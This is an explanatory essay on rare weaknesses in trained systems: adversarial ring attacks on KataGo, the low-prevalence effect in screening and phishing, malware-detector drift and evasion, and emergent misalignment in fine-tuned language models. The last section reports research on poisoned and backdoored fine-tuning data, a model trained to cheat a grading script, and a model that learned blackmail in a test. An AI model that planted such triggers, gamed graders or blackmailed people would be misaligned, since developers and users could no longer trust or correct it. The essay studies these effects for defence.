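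In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group. A player captures an enemy group of any size or shape by occupying every empty point next to it.

### How KataGo learns

KataGo's neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before each move, the program also searches ahead through promising moves and sequences of replies, using the network to assess the resulting positions. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) estimate that KataGo surpasses human players at about 64 visits.

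The program improves by playing against itself. Training shifts the network's probabilities toward the moves the search rated highly, because the search looks further ahead than the network does alone. It also shifts the network's estimates toward the results of the games. The improved network then plays the next games. According to KataGo's training page, volunteers had contributed more than 95 million games to the current training run by July 2026.

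This procedure reduces the network's average error, which is the sum over all positions of

(share of training positions) × (error in that position).

Suppose large rings of stones appear in one training position in a million, and the network misjudges all of them. Correcting this would remove only one mistake per million positions, so training puts almost no pressure on the network to do so.

Self-play can also keep such positions rare. Both sides use the same network, so if it wrongly rates a ring as safe, neither side is likely to attack it, and the capture that would expose the mistake seldom happens. More self-play games would mostly add positions that strong players with the same evaluations tend to reach.

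### Winning by playing badly

Wang and colleagues trained their adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It began with random weights, learned only from its own moves, and faced early, weak versions of KataGo before stronger ones.

The first adversary exploited a loophole in the computer scoring rules. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under those rules. The researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained a second adversary, which found the ring attack.

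In this attack, the adversary places a small group of stones, which KataGo surrounds. KataGo's stones form a ring around the group, and the adversary gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group, as an amateur would know to do, but it plays elsewhere until the adversary captures the whole ring and wins. For most of the game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is above 99%, and it often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

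The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. More search lowered the adversary's win rate slowly, to 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million, although the researchers played only 50 games at each of these two settings. Ten million visits can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The search looks ahead but still depends on the network's evaluations of the positions it reaches, so it can fail to detect the threat until the capture is close.

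Amateurs beat the adversary, so it did not win through general skill. Its strategy also did not depend on an exact sequence of moves that only a computer could find, because a human could learn it. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

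The adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never trained against. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs should win almost no games at this level. People have since used ring attacks to beat several other leading programs.

### Three defences

KataGo's developers had a way to correct such blind spots before anyone discovered this one. In the forum post *KataGo 1.9.0 released!* (2021), KataGo's main developer, lightvector, explained that training games could start from positions supplied by hand. The program plays on from these positions and learns from the results as it does from any other game. From December 2022, about 0.08% of training games started from positions based on the ring attack, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent.

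Tseng and colleagues tested this defence first. The defended KataGo never lost to the original adversary. The researchers then retrained the adversary against the defended KataGo, using 8% as much computing as the defence had used. The retrained adversary won 92% of its games, using a slight variation on the old attack.

Another adversary exploited Go's ban on moves that repeat an earlier board position, rather than using a ring. It arranged the stones so that KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit and then needed a recapture that the rule prohibited. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network received a list of the moves that the rule made illegal.

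The second defence took nine rounds of training. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and the researchers then retrained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo rarely lost to the earlier adversaries, but the last adversary still beat it in 59% of games at 4,096 visits.

The researchers also trained a new adversary, starting from an early version of Wang's program that had not yet learned the ring attack. The adversary never played the intermediate versions of KataGo, and its training used less than 5% as much compute as the defender's. It still learned another form of the ring attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits. Its success depended on limited search, though, and it won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits.

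For the third defence, the researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network's filters are small, so information about distant parts of the board has to pass through many layers. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network learns a local method of judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large groups. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly.

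The new program learned only from its own games and reached about the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, winning two of three games against professionals. Wang's original adversary beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. The retrained adversary beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits.

| Defence | Adversary | Adversary's training compute (share of defender's) | Wins at 512 visits | Wins at 4,096 | Wins at 65,536 |
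|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring attack | 10% | – | 97% | – |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | Two-stone trick | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| Ring positions in training (May 2024) | Retrained ring attack | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Last adversary of the series | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| Nine rounds | New adversary | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 467% | – | – | 78% |

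The transformer's adversary used more computing than its victim because the victim had only a short training run. Most of that computing went into training Wang's original adversary. Retraining it took about 409 days on one graphics processor, compared with 563 for training the transformer program. This attack therefore needed much more computing, relative to its victim's training, than the others did.

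The defences made KataGo harder for attackers to beat, but the version that had gone through nine rounds lost 66% of its games to the undefended network it started from, with both playing at 4,096 visits. Finding new attacks during those rounds also took 18 times as much computing as training against them. A developer who wants to defend against attacks before anyone uses them has to do both the searching and the training.

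### Architecture or training data?

Because the transformer was also vulnerable, Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause of the weakness and name self-play as a likely remaining candidate. A program that plays only against itself may learn a way of judging groups that works in its own games but fails on rings. The researchers do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better, or that the problem lies in deep learning more generally.

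A later experiment suggests that self-play may not be the only cause of this weakness. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a convolutional network and a network that mixed convolutional and transformer layers on a million games between strong human players. Each network then played 720 games against Wang's adversary from positions where a ring had already begun to form. The attack succeeded in 70% of games against the convolutional network and 24% against the mixed network.

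Neither network had learned from self-play, so the weakness can arise without it. But strong human players probably build large, vulnerable rings about as rarely as KataGo does, because a competent opponent would not let the attack succeed. Human games may therefore have the same gap as self-play games. If so, the likely cause is training only on games between competent players, whether the players are people or programs.

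The two networks had learned from the same games, so architecture also mattered in this comparison. But the 24% does not measure how well the mixed network would resist an adversary trained against it. Tseng's transformer also looked fairly safe against the original adversary, then lost most of its games to a retrained one.

The first two defences are a further test because they changed the training data but kept the convolutional design. Training on ring positions stopped the old attack, so KataGo could learn to handle those rings with that design. But this learning did not carry over reliably to rings of a different size or with a different group inside, even though people find these variations about equally easy to defend against.

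Missing data can explain why KataGo misjudged rings at first, but not why it kept misjudging new ones after training on many examples. Explaining the later errors requires looking at the network's inductive bias, which determines what it treats as similar. An amateur who understands that an opponent can surround a ring like any other group can apply the idea to rings of any shape, but KataGo seems to have learned something narrower. The transformer had the same problem, so the bias at fault is probably not specific to convolution.

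### One opponent is not every opponent

KataGo trains against an opponent that tries to win every game, but its win rate in self-play doesn't measure how well it resists attack. Any program wins half its games on average against an exact copy of itself, whether it is a beginner or a champion. A better measure of resistance to attack is the program's lowest win rate against any possible opponent. For the undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits, that rate is at most 2.7%.

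Wang and colleagues point out that idealized forms of self-play lead to a strategy that nobody can exploit. Real training falls short because it covers only a tiny part of a game with about 10¹⁷² possible positions. Researchers had also argued that strong players of games like Go can mostly be ranked, so that a player who beats a stronger one will beat a weaker one too. The ring attack is an exception because KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo.

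Robustness should in principle be easier to achieve in Go than in image classification. Every Go position has a best move, so a player doesn't need to randomize to be safe, as they would in matching pennies. A player who always found the best move would be as strong and as hard to exploit as possible. KataGo therefore lost strength over the nine rounds because of the limits of its network and training, not because Go forces a trade-off between strength and robustness.

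Programs trained by self-play can also do well with one player and badly with another outside Go. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a program that learned by self-play to move around a shared space with a partner it could not see. It scored 240 with a copy of itself but only 4.6 with an adversarial partner. The program relied on both players passing each other clockwise, as its copies always did.

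Searching ahead gave partial protection in a card game, as it had in Go. Rubin (2026), in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic*, repeated an earlier attack on ByteRL, a champion program that plays without search, and the trained attacker won about 90% of games. Attackers trained in the same way won 62% and 69% against two versions of Rubin's own program, which did search. Rubin's program also had some advantage in these tests because it knew which cards were in the opponent's deck.

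Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a more varied population of opponents, or updating a program while it is under attack. Updating would address an advantage that every adversary in these experiments had, which is that the KataGo they attacked had fixed weights and could lose in the same way indefinitely. A person who lost a large ring of stones would probably watch for the trick in the next game.

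### KataGo since 2024

KataGo's release notes, collected under *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), describe an optional feature from October 2025 that helps with blind spots during analysis. If a user explores a line of play and the search finds a good move it had missed, KataGo can use that move when the user returns to an earlier position. This helps when a person already suspects a mistake, but an adversary in a real game won't show KataGo where to look.

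In the summer of 2026, KataGo's developers released transformer-based networks. *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. These are improvements in ordinary play, where Tseng's transformer also did well, so resistance to ring attacks has to be tested separately.

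KataGo can also lose to a person who plays well and gets a head start. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one. Yangcheng Evening News (2026), in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, reports that Shin started each game with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points, and had five hours to think. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns. In the second game, Shin chose an opening that left little open space and protected his early lead. He won that game by 4.5 points and the last by 11.5, as Kang (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*.

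A month later, Ke Jie, a former world number one who lost 3–0 to the program AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people could now beat the best Go programs by playing nonsensically. According to Phoenix New Media's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), Ke said this worked even when the program started with nine extra stones, as KataGo had against Pelrine. He did not demonstrate this against a particular version, so the remark is weak evidence about the newest networks.

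## Security screening: rare threats and malware that changes

KataGo's training contained almost no large rings, so the program never learned to judge them. People searching for rare threats can fail even when they know what to look for. An airport screener may easily spot a gun in an X-ray image when guns are common, but overlook the same gun when guns are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Much of it comes from the reasonable prior that a rare event probably isn't happening now.

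### Why a rare threat calls for strong evidence

Suppose a screener catches 90% of dangerous bags and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. If 500 of 1,000 bags are dangerous, the screener raises 450 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so an alarm is right 90% of the time. If only 10 are dangerous, it raises 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so an alarm is right about 8% of the time. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* gives a medical version, in which 11 people in 1,000 test positive for a disease and only one of them has it.

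Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the reason:

odds of a threat after looking = odds before looking × strength of the evidence.

The strength of the evidence from an image is how many times more likely a dangerous bag is to produce that image than a harmless one. If half the bags are dangerous, any strength above 1 makes a threat more likely than not, but if only 1% are, the strength has to exceed 99 because the odds start at 1 to 99.

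To see how this affects misses, suppose the screener gives each bag a suspicion score. The scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 for harmless bags and 2.56 for dangerous ones. A cut-off halfway between, at 1.28, produces the screener who is right about 90% of both kinds. If a share p of the bags is dangerous and a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, the best cut-off is

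1.28 + ln((1 − p)/(p × k))/2.56.

| Bags that are dangerous (p) | Badness of a miss (k) | Threats missed | Harmless bags flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 1 | 34% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 1 | 70% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 50 | 16% | 6% |

With 100 dangerous bags among 10,000, the halfway cut-off produces about 1,000 mistakes. The cut-off in the third row produces only 80, but 70 of those are missed threats. An airport that considers a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm should use the cut-off in the last row and accept about 600 needless searches.

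### What screeners do

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed that people looking for a target among other objects miss it much more often when it seldom appears. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, write that making a target rarer, with nothing else changed, can raise the miss rate from 10% to between 30% and 40%, or more. They combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity moved people's cut-off by an average of 1.8 standard deviations toward answering "no", but had no reliable effect on how well they could tell targets from other objects. The 1.8 figure may be too high, because smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, as happens when journals favour striking results.

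People therefore adjust in the direction that Bayes' rule recommends, but apparently less than they would if they only wanted to minimize mistakes. In the model above, missing 35% of threats at 1% prevalence would be the best policy for someone who thinks a miss is about ten times as bad as a false alarm.

Searchers also give up sooner when targets are rare. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, they look at fewer objects in each image and answer "no" faster. This too makes sense if time is valuable, since searching longer will seldom reveal a threat.

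Trained radiologists and airport security officers also show the effect, according to studies cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026). HealthManagement's *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study of professional mammogram readers by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe. The readers missed 30% of the cancers during ordinary clinical work, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common.

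The expectation suits everyday searches, where a miss usually does little harm. Misses matter more in screening, but Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* explains that we have little voluntary control over this behaviour, so telling ourselves that a search is important doesn't help much. Wolfe and others tried several remedies, including pairs of searchers and forced delays. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked. This also increased false alarms, as one would expect if it moved the cut-off for reporting a target without improving people's ability to distinguish targets from other items.

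Feedback can make the problem worse, however. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift toward answering "no" when experimenters told people after every trial whether they were right, probably because nearly all the feedback confirmed that "no" was correct. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people instead broaden a category as its members become rare. Most real screeners seldom learn what they missed, so lab experiments with constant feedback may overstate the effect at airports.

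### An attacker needs only one miss

A screener who minimizes mistakes over all bags can miss most threats, because threats are so rare that missing them adds few mistakes to the total. An attacker cares only whether their own bag gets through. In the third row of the table, the screener is wrong about fewer than 1% of bags, but someone who brings a weapon has a 70% chance of getting it through.

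Attackers can also choose the kind of threat that screeners expect least. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If one threat in ten were very rare and the rest were common, players would catch about 86% of threats that arrived at random, but only 27% of those from smugglers who deliberately chose very rare items.

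Attackers have similar opportunities in email, where phishing messages imitate trustworthy senders to trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful links. In *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), people handled 300 emails in a simulated office job, with attacks making up 1%, 5% or 20% of the total. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, although each person in that condition saw only about three. Accuracy declined logarithmically, falling by a similar amount each time the share of attacks fell by the same factor.

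Sawyer and Hancock call the result a "prevalence paradox", because a filter that blocks most attacks makes people worse at catching the rest. But the filter is still worth having. Suppose 1,000 of 5,000 emails are attacks and people miss 10% of them, so 100 succeed. A filter that removes 95% of the attacks leaves 50. If people still missed 10%, five would succeed. If the low-prevalence effect raised their miss rate to 40%, 20 would succeed, which is still 80% fewer than without the filter.

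Training with more phishing emails changes people's expectations but doesn't make them better judges. In *Does Penalty Help People Learn to Detect Phishing Emails?*, Singh, Aggarwal and Gonzalez (2024) trained 593 people on 40 emails each, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were phishing. The more phishing emails people had seen, the more likely they were to call an email phishing afterwards. The share made no reliable difference to how well they could tell phishing from genuine emails, though people in the 50% and 75% groups became more overconfident. Taking away a point for each wrong answer made no difference either. All three shares were much higher than most people see at work, where the increased tendency to call emails phishing might fade.

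Even a low miss rate gives a persistent attacker good odds. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed simulated phishing emails sent to more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organization over eight months. A typical email fooled 10% of those who received it, but over 56% of the employees clicked on at least one. The formula gives 57% for eight emails at 10% each. It fits because avoiding one email was a poor guide to whether someone would avoid the next. Training after a mistake lowered the average failure rate by only 2%.

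The same arithmetic can help the defender. In *Phish Out of Water*, Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tested more than 50,000 Walmart employees with a phishing email, which 7.22% clicked and 16.81% reported. If ten employees received such an email and acted independently, the chance of at least one click would be 53%, but the chance of at least one report would be 84%. A quick report could let the security team block the attack for everyone else, so a company doesn't have to rely on every employee to spot it.

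### Detectors that age

Software does much of this screening. A malware detector is a classifier that labels programs harmful or harmless, often using features such as the permissions an app requests. Its accuracy usually declines after release because software changes. Security researchers call all such changes concept drift, a term the rest of machine learning uses more narrowly. Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025) explain in *ADAPT* that the different kinds of change are hard to separate in practice.

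The drift is partly natural, as when phone systems gain functions that honest developers start using, and partly adversarial, because malware authors change their programs to escape detection. Alam and colleagues found that, in two collections of Android apps, detectors' confidence fell more for malware than for harmless software.

For years, many researchers accidentally hid this problem by mixing files from different dates, training a detector on a random portion and testing it on the rest. Suppose a new family of malware with 200 variants appears in June. If a random 80% of files are used for training, about 160 of the variants will be in the training set and 40 in the test set, so the detector will be tested on close relatives of files it was trained on. A detector released in May would not have been trained on any of them. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware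 Forensic Triage* (Alharbi and Syed, 2026) credits an earlier study, TESSERACT, with showing that such tests had inflated the results of Android detectors.

TESSERACT also identified a second source of inflation, test sets with an unrealistic share of malware. Its effect shows up in F1, a common score that combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of malware caught):

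F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall).

A detector that catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 2% of harmless files has an F1 of 0.94 if half the files are malware. If 10% are malware, its F1 is 0.87, because a larger share of its alarms are false.

Malware detectors can quickly lose accuracy when tested on files newer than their training data. Alharbi and Syed cite an Android detector, trained on one year of data, whose F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) followed a Windows detector that relied on static features, which describe a file without running it. Its F1 fell from 0.975 to 0.91 in a year. Many static features are shortcuts that often accompany malware but do no harm themselves. Saul and colleagues combined this detector with Google's Gemini 3, which analysed reports of what each program did when it ran in isolation,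 and with detection rules that Gemini had generated from such reports. The combined system still had an F1 of 0.975 after a year. Malware authors can give up a file's outward features more easily than its harmful behaviour. But the files dated from 2019 and 2020, and Gemini 3 is much newer, so it may have benefited from training data about malware that the test treated as unknown.

Gemini on its own caught 96% of malware but also flagged 8.8% of harmless programs. Saul and colleagues considered this unusable because malware is rare. If one file in 1,000 were malware, about 99% of Gemini's alarms would be false.

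The usual remedy for drift is to retrain on recent files, but experts have to label them first, and experts are scarce. Alam and colleagues note that the delay leaves users exposed to new threats. Experts may also miss rare cases. Caplin, Duhaime and colleagues (2026) warn that the low-prevalence effect biases people who label rare events, such as fraud, for AI systems. Some detectors avoid the wait by training on their own high-confidence predictions. This can work while change is gradual, but if a detector labels new malware as harmless, training on that label reinforces the error.

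### Keeping up with change and resisting attack

Retraining on recent malware might also protect against deliberate evasion, since recent malware includes programs written to evade detection. McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, tested this with seven types of detector and about 225,000 Android apps from 2021 to 2024, a tenth of them malware. They trained the detectors on apps from 2021 or 2022 and tested them on apps from later years. They also trained an attacking program to alter malware so that it would get past detectors and still do harm.

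The first measure is F1 score over time, the average height of the curve formed by joining a detector's monthly F1 scores with straight lines. It runs from 0 to 100, and a detector that starts well but gets much worse over time scores low. The second measure is the attacker's success rate, the share of originally detected malware that got past a detector after alteration, with up to 20 attempts allowed on each sample. The attacker had full access to the detector while learning in the stronger threat setting, but in the weaker one it learned on a substitute and saw only the real detector's verdicts.

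| How the detectors were trained | F1 over time | Attacker's success with full access | Attacker's success with verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, on ordinary data | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Retraining every month on new samples | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Adversarial training at the start | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training at the start, then ordinary monthly retraining | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
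| Monthly retraining that includes new attacks | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Monthly retraining on 400 newly labelled apps nearly doubled the F1 score but left the attacker almost as successful as before. Adversarial training nearly stopped the attacker but added less than three points to the F1 score, and ordinary retraining afterwards undid some of the protection. Adapting to change and resisting an attacker were therefore separate problems, even for the same detectors and apps, and only retraining that included fresh attacks every month handled both.

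The two problems still affect each other. In the weaker setting, the attacker got 70% of malware past the detectors when it dated from their training period, and 95% when it dated from three years later. Keeping a detector up to date therefore helps, but not enough to make it hard to fool.

None of the detectors was good in absolute terms. A detector would get an F1 score of 49 if it caught 49% of malware and 49% of its alarms were correct. The average score was about 80 in the first month, before any retraining, so most of the loss came later. The definition of malware also made the task difficult. McFadden and colleagues counted an app as malware if at least two antivirus programs flagged it. When they required at least four, the share of 2022 malware that detectors misclassified fell from 63.8% to 46.9%.

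The separation is clear in this experiment, which McFadden and colleagues repeated with ten random starting points and two training years. But they studied only Android apps from one store, with one set of possible alterations, so other kinds of malware or features based on behaviour might give a different result. An adversarially trained image classifier did no better than expected on new photographs, which provides some independent support.

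The near-zero success rates also need a qualification, because the attackers in the table learned once and then stopped. KataGo's first defence looked perfect against such an adversary but failed once the adversary had retrained. McFadden and colleagues' detectors held up better. With adversarial training, they let through 9.9% of attempts by an attacker that could learn afresh against them. In another test, the detectors had trained against only half of the possible alterations. An attacker limited to that half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but one that could use all the alterations succeeded 91.3% of the time. A defender who retrains every month would therefore also have to keep finding out what new things attackers can do.

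## Fine-tuned language models: traits that go together in text

Text contains clues about its writer. A letter that ends "your obedient servant" probably dates from the 19th century, and its writer probably held 19th-century views on medicine and marriage too. Period, vocabulary, competence and intent tend to go together in text because each writer has a combination of traits that stays the same from page to page. A language model can therefore predict text better if it uses one trait to infer others.

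Engineers can break up these clusters in fine-tuning data by collecting thousands of examples of the only trait they want the model to learn. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to give outdated names for birds. The model then answered questions on other subjects as if it were living in the 19th century.

Another of their datasets mixed about 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Naming Wagner as a favourite composer, as one answer did, is harmless, but together the 90 answers identify Hitler. The questions for these answers all asked for the same unusual format. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on this data. When a question asked for that format, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to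 unrelated questions were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile in ways that developers try to prevent.

### Insecure code

The best-known case comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This is misgeneralization, in which a model behaves competently in new conditions but follows a different rule from the one its trainer intended.

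The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that the researchers picked those questions because they produced interesting behaviour. The rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance, and this lower figure is a better guide to how far the change spread.

Two control datasets narrow down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code, but the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security. Neither produced broad misalignment on the standard questions, so training on insecure code is not enough to cause it. What the request implied about the assistant's motives also seemed to matter.

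Bad advice has a similar effect. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, but correct answers did not. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, so losing that training can't fully explain it.

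Insecure code produces the effect less reliably in other models. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it in both training runs, and those two had more than 200 billion weights. Bad advice can produce it in smaller models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, trained four open models of 7 to 27 billion weights on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The models then gave misaligned answers to the eight questions 17% to 35% of the time, compared with at most 0.4% after training on good advice.

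### An inference about the assistant

One explanation is that fine-tuning works like inferring what kind of assistant would give the training answers. Suppose the odds that the assistant is malicious rather than helpful start at 1 to 10,000, and that a malicious assistant is ten times as likely to leave a security hole without mentioning it. By Bayes' rule, each example multiplies the odds by ten, so four examples make them even and eight make them 10,000 to 1. If the user asks for insecure code for a class, a helpful assistant would supply it too, so the odds hardly change.

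A third kind of assistant, one that sabotages code but is otherwise helpful, also fits the data. It predicts the training examples as well as the malicious one does, so more examples like them can't change the odds between the two. Those odds depend only on the prior, and people who secretly sabotage one kind of work but are honest and kind in everything else are rare in text. The engineers' data fit this rare character, but the model generalized as if the data came from the more common malicious one.

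If this is right, adding ordinary helpful conversations should rule out an assistant that is malicious everywhere, but not one that is malicious only in settings that resemble the bad data. Dubiński and colleagues' results fit this prediction. In the table, a cue is something in the prompt that resembles the training data, such as a request to format the answer as a Python string. The questions had nothing to do with code.

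| Model and training data | Misaligned without a cue | Misaligned with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insecure code only | 20% | 65% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% helpful chat | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chat | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% |

The last row weakens one of the original controls. Including a legitimate request in the training data removed the misalignment on standard tests, but some of it returned when the prompt mentioned a class. With the same prompt, GPT-4.1 trained on secure code showed almost no misalignment. GPT-4o trained on the teaching data showed only 0.3%, so the size of this hidden effect depends on the model.

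Clean data can strengthen the effect of bad data. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on solutions that cheated a grading script, with a prompt that made passing the script the only goal. With that prompt, 7% of the model's answers were misaligned, about the same as before training. When only 20% of the training data was cheating examples and the rest was clean examples with a normal prompt, the rate was 16%. They explain this with a simple regression. If the prompt and the task always appear together, the model can link the bad behaviour to the task, but adding clean examples without the prompt makes the prompt the better predictor. This explanation doesn't require the model to represent a character.

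### Changing the training prompt

The teaching control suggests a remedy: giving the model a reason for the bad answers that is innocent, or at least specific to the prompt. Inoculation prompting adds a sentence to the prompt during training and removes it afterwards. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) used "You are a malicious, evil assistant". If the prompt already accounts for the insecure code, the code is no evidence about how the assistant behaves without that prompt. The added sentence substantially reduced broad misalignment in three settings, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues write that Anthropic reported reductions of 75% to 90% in its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and that it has begun using the method for its Claude models.

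However, some prompts can bring the misalignment back. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 models inoculated in this way gave misaligned answers under prompts as harmless as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". In models inoculated against the Hitler data with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", even an instruction never to adopt an unexpected character could bring back the Hitler persona. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the more closely the model's internal activity under a prompt resembles its activity under the training prompt, the more of the suppressed behaviour returns. A developer who knows the training prompt could use this similarity to choose test prompts.

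Some changes to the training data reduce the problem further. Dubiński and colleagues trained models to give false answers to trivia questions, then restored the inoculation prompt. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time when another model had written the training answers, but 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 18.4% after training on plain answers and 3.1% after training on answers with written reasoning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moved the inoculation to an earlier stage of training. This cut misalignment outside the training subject from 41% to 17%, about as much as an inoculation prompt did, but worked less well within the subject.

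### Characters inside the model

If models learn characters from text before fine-tuning, researchers should be able to find traces of those characters. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into many separate features, to look for features that became more active after training on bad answers. One of the strongest, which they called the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding this feature to the activity of the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the activity of the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their four models. In the largest, boosting a single feature made 62% of answers misaligned, a higher share than any of their fine-tuning produced.

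These features came from the models' earlier training, which supports the idea of a prior. Vetter and colleagues then ranked a million web pages by how strongly each activated the harmful features, and the top pages included many about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written pages didn't reliably cause misalignment, which a simple version of the idea would not predict. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same pages did cause it, in up to 10.4% of answers, compared with 4.0% when the source pages were random. Perhaps the questions and answers had more effect because an answer in a villain's manner is evidence about the assistant, whereas a page about a villain shows only that villains exist. The effect could also depend on some quality of machine-written text, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

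In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) ran identical answers through a model with 14 billion weights twice, first with a prompt calling the speaker reckless and then with one calling the speaker cautious. The difference in internal activity gave a small set of directions that represent who is speaking. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions changed nothing. This is strong evidence that the effect passes through those directions. But the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so it may have prevented learning from the bad data altogether. Nadaf's experiment also did not reproduce the original contrast between insecure code and the teaching version. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure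 code and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after training on the teaching version.

Traits can spread in more realistic training too. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied a Gemini model that had learned from another model's answers and picked up unwanted habits, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed these habits, but deleting the prompts did not. The remaining answers must have carried the traits in some form that nobody had identified.

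### Rival explanations

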